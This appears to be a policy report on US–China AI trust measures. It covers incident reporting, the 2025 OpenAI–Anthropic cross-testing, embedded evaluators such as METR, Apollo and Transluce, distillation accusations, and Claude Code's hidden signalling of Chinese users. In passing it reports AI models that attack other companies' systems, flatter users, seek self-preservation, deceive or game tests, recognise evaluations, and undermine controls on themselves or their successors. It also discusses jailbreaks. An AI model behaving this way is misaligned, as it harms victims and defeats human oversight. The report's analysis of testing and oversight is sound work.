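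False alarms are a practical reason to keep officials between developers and foreign governments. Suppose a developer screens 10,000 unusual agent runs in a month, two of which have entered somebody else's systems. The screening flags both, but it also flags one in 500 of the harmless runs, so the developer has 22 alerts, 20 of them false. If each went straight to officials in Beijing, they would soon stop reading them. A second check that took a day and removed 19 of the 20 false alerts would leave three alerts, two of them real. The delay would be worthwhile for most incidents, but perhaps not for an attack still in progress on a hospital or a power grid.

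A company also has an interest in how people describe its incident. "Test misconfiguration" and "the model attacked a company" may both be true of the same intrusion, but the first makes it sound like a clerical error. OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to Australian patients' records is reassuring only to the extent that the company searched thoroughly. A government that passed on such a statement would lend it official credibility, and would damage its own credibility if the statement turned out to be wrong. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But an outside investigation takes too long to replace the first message to a foreign government, though it can correct that message later.

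These objections apply most strongly to letting companies send official alerts to a rival government on their own. They apply much less to requiring a company to tell its own government and the victim within hours, and to keep an engineer on call for both. The government would still decide what to tell its rival and be responsible for the message. Meanwhile, companies could share information about flaws with each other, as the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to do, without waiting for diplomats.

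The rules in force in mid-2026 did not provide such an arrangement. SB 53 gave companies too long to report and sent their reports to a state office, while under the European code companies would inform Brussels but not Washington. The task force's October demand for immediate reporting comes closest. To make it work with the new channel, the government would have to define which incidents companies should report and name an office that takes reports at night. It would also have to tolerate some false alarms, because a company that expects to be punished for one will wait until it is sure.

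## What happened when companies let others test their models?

Of the six measures on the 2023 list, outsiders can learn the most from red teaming, if the testers get enough access. Shoker and colleagues' main example was an event at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, held days after they published. The organisers later counted 2,244 participants, who each had 50 minutes at a laptop, and more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. Participants did not know whose model they were attacking. Shoker and colleagues noted that the Biden administration wanted to learn whether the models met the standards in two American policy documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The event showed that companies would let strangers attack their products. However, no company tested another's model, and a Chinese official would have had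 little interest in whether a model complied with the Blueprint.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published results on 27 August. They hoped to find problems that their own tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI called the joint effort the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

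OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies worked through an application programming interface (API), the connection paying customers use to send questions to a model from their own software. Neither saw the other's training data or unreleased models, but each relaxed some safeguards outside the model. This matters because a tester who asks about nerve agents and gets a refusal needs to know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the question.

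Anthropic looked for "sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, and supporting human misuse" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In its published findings, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they were too willing to help simulated users who wanted to do harm. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy.

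OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but more vulnerable than its own o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. In tests of hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models declined fewer and got more wrong.

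Which company did better on hallucination depends on how one weighs correct answers against false ones. In an invented example, two models each get 100 hard questions. One declines 70, answers 12 correctly and gets 18 wrong. The other declines 10, answers 40 correctly and gets 50 wrong. The second model gives more than three times as many correct answers and nearly three times as many false ones. A hospital might prefer the first model, and a student with time to check the answers might prefer the second. The real results followed the same pattern, and two governments that tested each other's models could argue over which did better with much less goodwill.

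OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models far better than its rival's. It also said that GPT-5, which it released after the tests, had improved on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. A company has an interest in saying such things about its newest product, but the claim also suggests that the two companies had been worried about the same problems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* identifies sycophancy as a risk that both companies observed.

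The best evidence that the exchange was honest is that Anthropic published a finding in favour of its competitor's model, o3, which a company that wanted only to advertise would have left out. But all the models were already on sale, so the exchange could not have delayed any release, and outsiders could learn nothing from it about what either company was developing.

The testing also took place during a dispute over the same kind of access. In early August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary API access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's technical staff using Anthropic's coding tool for internal tests shortly before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering its models or using them to build competing products.

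OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and checked its answers to prompts about topics such as self-harm and defamation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*. An OpenAI spokesperson called such testing "industry standard" and said Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Such a limit is hard to enforce because a company that sends a rival's model 1,000 coding problems could leave the same record of questions whether it was looking for dangerous hacking skills or measuring how far ahead the rival is.

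### The agreement that the companies did not conclude

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed with their lawyers a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the talks that September, and *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), summarised the terms. Each company would test the other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each would have API access to the other's released models, but not to unreleased ones, and both would promise not to keep the other's data.

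*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks got as far as formal contracting. It relies on the podcast *The AI Daily Brief*, which summarized the reporting and said that "at some point the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons". Neither company seems to have explained publicly what happened.

Ehsan infers three possible explanations. The first is that testing would show a rival where a model is weak. The second is that a tester collects many answers from the model and could use them for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. The third is legal liability. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar testing scheme at a conference, said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it.

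Given the reported terms, liability is a more plausible explanation than distillation or secrecy. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to deal with distillation. Secrecy would have been a stronger objection if the agreement had covered unreleased models, but these models were already available to any customer, including hackers looking for weaknesses. A written warning from the only other company with comparable expertise would help anyone who later sued, and a binding agreement would produce such warnings regularly. But the companies had published warnings about each other's models in 2025, apparently without legal trouble. They may also have decided that the agreement wasn't worth much because it covered only models already on the market.

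Even a modest agreement between two American companies failed in legal review, despite a successful trial. Ehsan concludes that cross-company testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary, because the first company to adopt it takes on legal risk that its competitors avoid. If every developer had to take part, none would be worse off than its rivals. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about why the agreement failed. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other and make it harder for smaller ones to compete, without making anyone much safer.

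### Why put testers inside the company?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. The evaluator can read internal documents, question staff and examine models long before their release. This avoids two problems with cross-company testing, because the evaluator does not sell a competing model and can assess more than finished products.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this design. Apollo, an evaluation company that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, argues that outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such testing could not have caught it. A model used inside the company might also run copies of itself without permission, or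 interfere with the training of its successor, months before any customer can use it. And many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For instance, testing the model alone won't reveal whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

Apollo Research also mentions evaluation awareness. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. An evaluator who can read records of the model's ordinary work depends less on tests the model might recognise.

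Anthropic's Dario Amodei turned the idea into a company commitment on 12 September 2026, as the first part of a wider plan for slowing AI development. Amodei, as quoted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), wanted evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how models are trained as well as the finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the step whether or not others followed. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

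The two companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reported that within a month both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

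According to one of Reuters' sources, the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an outsider needs to judge the risk. In these negotiations, safety research was evidently harder to separate from performance research than was assumed in the 2023 proceedings.

### What did Anthropic and OpenAI allow?

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Their work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

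| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Six from Apollo, plus staff from the other three |
| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots: six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
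| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools, but Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The main point of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) is that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

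The most detailed public account of OpenAI's terms comes from Transluce, an assessor. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. From early December they were to have access to a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally. They can read many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, as well as the models' raw chains of thought, which are the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

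Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each staff member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees the company. The committee will get the full, unredacted report.

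Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to what Amodei promised, though even a narrow power to redact gives some editorial control.

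The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most important restriction for anyone outside OpenAI. Suppose that Transluce runs the same test 100 times on each of two OpenAI models. A model already on sale deceives its testers once, and a stronger internal model does so 15 times. Transluce can publish the first result but not the second. Its report would be accurate, but a foreign government that read it would be misled about the models OpenAI had in its data centres. The board committee would know the second result, but it has no duty to inform the Chinese government or even the US government.

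As a partial remedy, some assessors have secured the right to describe what they were not allowed to do. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and can say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, in tests and in everyday use inside the company. If Apollo reports that OpenAI withheld the records of everyday use, readers will know that a lack of findings about such use is not evidence that the models behaved well.

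METR's earlier work with Anthropic suggests what readers gain from this kind of access. Before any of its staff began working inside the company, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a version with five passages that the public did not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions.

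A later review focused on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In a public report that August, Anthropic said the speed-up was large but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

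Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and only someone with the private figures could have corrected that impression. How fast AI improves AI research is also one of the things a rival government would most want to know. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without most of the evidence behind it.

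### What does the White House Accord require?

On 29 September 2026, both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies to the US government. According to Anthropic, the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November pilots as a way of keeping this pledge, and Mowshowitz found that plausible. He also noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, and took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker one.

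The White House added deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work a month before minimum standards are due for the controls they may have to check. A company that hires early could help decide what its auditor looks for.

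The wording "auditors or evaluators" could mean very different kinds of work. An auditor usually checks whether a company did what it said it would do, such as testing every model before release, while an evaluator tries to find out what the model can do. A company with weak enough written procedures could pass an audit even if no outsider had examined its model. The evaluator's work matters more for reassuring another country, though the auditor's can show whether the company acts on what it learns.

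The companies may want to write the common standards themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an industry standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

### Can an evaluator that the company invites be independent?

Dave Karpf, whose broader complaint is that Amodei's plan suits Anthropic, thinks the comparison with banking fails. Bank supervisors have desks inside banks because the government requires it and backs them with large fines. Without that, Karpf argues, the industry captures its monitors, and this could happen through pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much from funders who have also invested in Anthropic, he says, they are not independent. If they earn a fifth of it for similar work alongside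 Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

Karpf's historical parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The example does not quite support his argument. American law required companies like Enron to have an outside audit, so Andersen had the state backing that Karpf says METR lacks. Its judgement was suspect largely because Enron paid it so much, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen's failure is therefore a better argument against letting evaluators depend on a company's money than for giving them government backing.

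METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than Andersen had, because it accepts no cash from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that this access is the companies' main product and could be worth millions of dollars. But an evaluator can't test a model without using it, and charging METR for each question would only limit how much it could test. The free access would be more worrying if METR relied on it for research unrelated to the company that provided it.

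Gyges has more serious doubts about METR's personal and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The financial ties are less direct. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. By Gyges's account, METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient but received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

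Anthropic's published criteria are meant to rule out some of this by asking for evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A rule about equity does not easily cover friendships, marriages or shared offices. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts and for "cool off periods", which presumably restrict moves between assessor and company. If so, these periods partly address Karpf's point about evaluators who hope to be hired.

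METR also has more money than Karpf's picture of underpaid apprentices suggests. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to pay for about 177 years of one person's work at $400,000 a year. Whether the new money makes METR more independent depends on who gave it.

Another problem is that there are few evaluators. METR had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, while Anthropic has thousands. A small team can still catch common failures by taking samples. Suppose a model evaded its monitoring in 50 of 10,000 records of risky model activity, and six evaluators read a random 200 of the 10,000. They would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. If there were only five such records, the chance would fall to about 10%. So six people might well notice that a company's monitoring was generally poor, but they could easily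 miss the rare event that leads to an international incident.

Gyges's last objection is that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The October terms, published a month later, only partly address this. Anthropic cannot veto a report, so an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the public. But no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR on for the next report, and METR's staff know it. METR's public correction of Anthropic's speed-up figure suggests that this has not made it timid. However, a dispute over how to describe 1.97 is mild, and a finding that could delay a profitable release would be a better test.

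These objections are strongest against the idea that embedded evaluators can replace regulators, and weaker if the alternative is no outside access at all. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight. Hugging Face has been in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as their access.

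### Testing across the US–China divide

No Chinese developer or evaluator has taken part in any of these arrangements, and there is no public sign of a similar exchange between an American company and a Chinese one. Even without an exchange, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because DeepSeek had released the models for anyone to download. Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT-5, and the leading American companies restrict the use of their models in China.

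Openly released models therefore let the United States study Chinese AI in a way that China cannot study American AI. But testers can learn little from a downloaded model about how the developer trained it, what safeguards the developer adds when serving it, or what stronger model the developer has not released. An evaluator embedded in the company could find out, but no government is likely to invite a rival's evaluators into its leading AI company soon.

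The present arrangements are far from meeting a rival state's needs. In the Stockholm inspections, the doubting state sent its own inspectors, whereas OpenAI approves the people who test its models, sets the scope of the testing and decides whether to allow more. NATO would have learned little from a favourable report if the Soviet Union had selected which NATO officers could inspect its exercises and which regiments they could write about.

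The current terms lack several things that a Chinese official would need in order to rely on METR's or Transluce's findings, the most basic being a reason to trust the evaluator. Chinese officials are unlikely to see an evaluator as neutral if a US company selected it under commitments made to the White House. They might accept a joint team as neutral, or an evaluator from a third country that both governments had approved. Either would make American companies and security agencies more nervous about leaks, with some reason. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held several companies' secrets would be an attractive target for any intelligence service.

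The official would also want to know that the tested model was the one in use. An evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and check it again later. That would work for one version, but companies update their models often, so the checks would have to continue for as long as the government wanted reassurance. Neither a six-week pilot nor an arrangement the company is free to end can provide that reassurance, because a rival would have to wonder what had happened after the evaluators left.

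Redactions are a harder problem. If the result for an internal model is redacted from an evaluator's report, Beijing may assume the worst. The companies could let evaluators publish a conclusion without the evidence, such as "no model in this company, released or not, passed the agreed threshold for helping to build a biological weapon". This would protect most technical secrets, and it would cover internal models, which Transluce's current terms do not allow. But it would reassure only a government that already trusted the evaluator.

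Governments might make more progress by agreeing on the tests before they argue about access. American and Chinese evaluators could agree on a method, run it at home on their own countries' models, and exchange the scores with an account of how they got them. Sharing testing methods, as Bessent promised for the next round of talks, would be a start. With a common method, both governments would mean the same thing by "dangerous" when they compared results. Even OpenAI and Anthropic could not take that for granted when they tested each other's models in 2025, because each used its own tests. Exchanging scores would not, however, reveal whether either side had cheated.

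## Would a rival government trust a foreign AI company?

If the United States and China exchange test scores or incident reports, each government will have to rely on what the other country's companies told that country's officials. Beijing's trust in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Washington's trust in Alibaba, would depend partly on how those companies have treated the other side.

An AI company could be useful to a rival government without being neutral. Washington and Moscow signed the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea while their navies were preparing to fight each other. Each could believe the other about a few matters, such as where an exercise would take place, because it could check for itself or because the other side had little to gain by lying. A rival government could believe a company about some matters for the same reasons. But some jobs, such as judging both countries' models,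 need a neutral party, and the leading American companies have made it hard for China to see them as neutral.

### American companies and American security

Anthropic has taken the clearest position. It already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by Chinese firms. A software company in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a company in Shanghai held 51% of its shares.

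Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can compel Chinese companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. A subsidiary might also use Claude to build software for the Chinese military, or to train models that compete with American ones. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive stressed the military and intelligence concern.

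The rule could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). That sacrifice makes the security motive more believable, although the rule may also protect Anthropic's future sales by slowing competitors. Either way, a Chinese official would conclude that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep its technology out of Chinese hands.

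Anthropic's head of national security was blunter before a Senate subcommittee that December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first". He said that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and urged the government not to sell China anything close to the top of the range. He also said that the party does not seek coexistence with the United States. A company that has told legislators this will find it hard to reassure Beijing.

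Chhabra wanted the US armed forces and intelligence agencies to use the best capabilities of every American frontier lab. He argued that competition among suppliers would give the military better and more reliable technology. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI presented its contract as help with administration, health care for service members and cyber defence. But China's defence ministry would still see that the companies that might vouch for the safety of American AI also work for the armed forces it worries about.

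A company might not be free to stay neutral even if it wanted to. According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, the export restrictions of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its newest models, Mythos and Fable, worldwide. Officials had feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could obtain the models. Fable returned on 1 July. If Anthropic had promised a foreign government continuous access to those models for safety tests, it would have broken that promise within days of an order from Washington.

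### Accusations of copying

American developers also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by distillation. They made some of these accusations before the US government made its own charge against six Chinese companies in September 2026, and others afterward.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | New, disguised methods of getting round OpenAI's defences |
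| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts |
| July | Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official | Moonshot | Large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 |
| 30 September | OpenAI | Moonshot | Wide-scale distillation |

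OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) objects to such copying on security as well as commercial grounds. It argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign labs could pass its capabilities on to military and surveillance agencies.

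Anthropic's evidence is fairly detailed. The company traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched information attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic's post describes these records without publishing them, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts.

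The alleged Alibaba campaign shows why such copying is hard to spot. Over its 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts, using data that only it and its partners hold.

Large numbers of exchanges also do not show how much Claude contributed to a Chinese model. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported the accusation that Moonshot had targeted Fable. A day later, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for it, and some noted technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

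The accusations damage trust in both directions. If they are true, Chinese developers used thousands of false identities to take what they could not buy, and Washington has good reason to doubt their word on other matters. Beijing will notice that Anthropic used its February post to argue for chip controls, which would hold back the companies it accused. Anthropic also says it shares technical indicators of the campaigns with "relevant authorities". A Chinese lab that gave Anthropic data about a safety incident would have to assume that the US government might see it.

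### The hidden code in Claude Code

Anthropic's attempt to catch copiers gave Beijing its own grounds for complaint. At the end of June 2026, a developer known as Thereallo took apart Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found that it had been secretly marking some users' requests. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026), an article for the Chinese developer site CSDN, explains how the marking worked.

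The program first checked whether the user had redirected its traffic through another address, as people in China often do to reach Claude. If so, it checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and compared the address with a list of Chinese domains, AI labs and account resellers. It then hid the results in the line that gave the model the date. For a computer on Chinese time, 2026-06-30 became 2026/06/30. Depending on the address, the apostrophe in "Today's date is" could stay normal or change to one of three near-identical characters. The two date formats and four apostrophes made eight possible signals, which Anthropic's servers could read at once but most people would never notice.

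Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the code had begun in March as an experiment to detect unauthorised resale and large-scale distillation. He said Anthropic had since adopted stronger defences and would remove the code in the 1 July release. The company had not told users about the code or mentioned it in the tool's release notes.

On 2 July Alibaba told its staff that it had listed Claude Code as high-risk software and would ban it at work from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reported the notice in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) places the ban amid several weeks of conflict between the two companies over Anthropic's copying accusation, so Alibaba may have had more than one motive.

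On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, officially warned that the "backdoor" could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. It told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Some later accounts, including Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), say the warning prompted Alibaba's ban, but Alibaba had announced the ban six days earlier.

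Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026). That is a fair point about its terms of service, but it does not answer the complaint about secrecy. "Backdoor" is probably too strong a word, since it usually means a hidden way into a system. The code that Thereallo described sent out a time zone and a category of address, which is much less than a user's name or files.

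The concealment matters more for CBMs than the amount of data. To check a promise about AI development, one side might have to run monitoring software written by the other, for instance to record what a data centre's chips were doing. After this episode, Chinese engineers would want to examine any American program's code in detail before installing it, and American engineers would presumably insist on doing the same with Chinese software.

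### Could Washington believe a Chinese company?

The US government doubts Chinese companies mainly because of their obligations to their own state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese developer could therefore give an honest account of an accident but leave out whatever the authorities told it to withhold. China's rules on reporting software flaws also make it hard to tell a Chinese lab anything in confidence.

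American companies have legal duties to their government too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can use a warrant to demand data that an American company stores abroad. But an American company can fight an order in open court, and Anthropic has quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. A Chinese company would find it much harder to defy its government in public. A foreign official would therefore be more likely to learn of government pressure on an American company than on a Chinese one.

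The US government has treated Chinese developers inconsistently. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, a label Alibaba is challenging. But the Commerce Department held off blacklisting DeepSeek, even though a committee of government agencies had judged the company a national security risk. AsiaOne attributes the delay to a wish to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing. American officials might likewise accept or reject a Chinese company's account of an incident for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

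Chinese companies also give outsiders less to check. Five of ten leading Chinese developers reportedly publish safety evaluations, but that count doesn't distinguish a thorough test for weapons knowledge from a short table of refusal rates. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored low on risk disclosure in the 2025 transparency index, which suggests that the content can be thin. Since 2023 China has required developers to assess the security of many AI services before offering them to the public. Much of this assessment concerns banned content, and the results go to regulators, not foreign governments.

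Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is a more promising partner. In July 2025 it published tests of AI models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the laboratory's risk evaluations were similar to his own company's, which should make the two organizations' results easier to compare. But the laboratory can't speak for Alibaba or DeepSeek, and it can't report on their unreleased models.

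### Where the two sides have met

Staff of American companies have nevertheless talked to Chinese experts. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had attended two confidential meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023. They met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on Middle East conflicts, arranged the talks. American, British and Chinese officials knew about them.

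The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy ideas that contributed to the debate around Britain's AI summit that November. They planned to meet again but announced no joint measure. The large Chinese technology companies Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance did not take part, so the American companies were talking to Chinese scholars rather than to their competitors. The talks gave the Americans a way to explain their worries about AI to people with access to Chinese officials, but not a way to find out what Chinese developers were building.

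Chinese and American companies signed the same voluntary safety commitments in May 2024, at a summit the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. The signatories included Zhipu AI, the Beijing developer now called Z.ai, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zhipu did not have to accept a text that Washington or an American competitor had put forward alone. The Geneva meetings also had a convener from outside the two countries.

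Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, sees more track-two dialogues but fewer chances for Chinese and American researchers to deal with each other directly. She recommends meeting online or in third countries, where experts could disagree without exposing their companies to political or regulatory trouble. One existing forum she mentions, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has mainly brought together scientists. There is little public record of the companies' part in such talks since Geneva.

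### Which jobs could a foreign company do?

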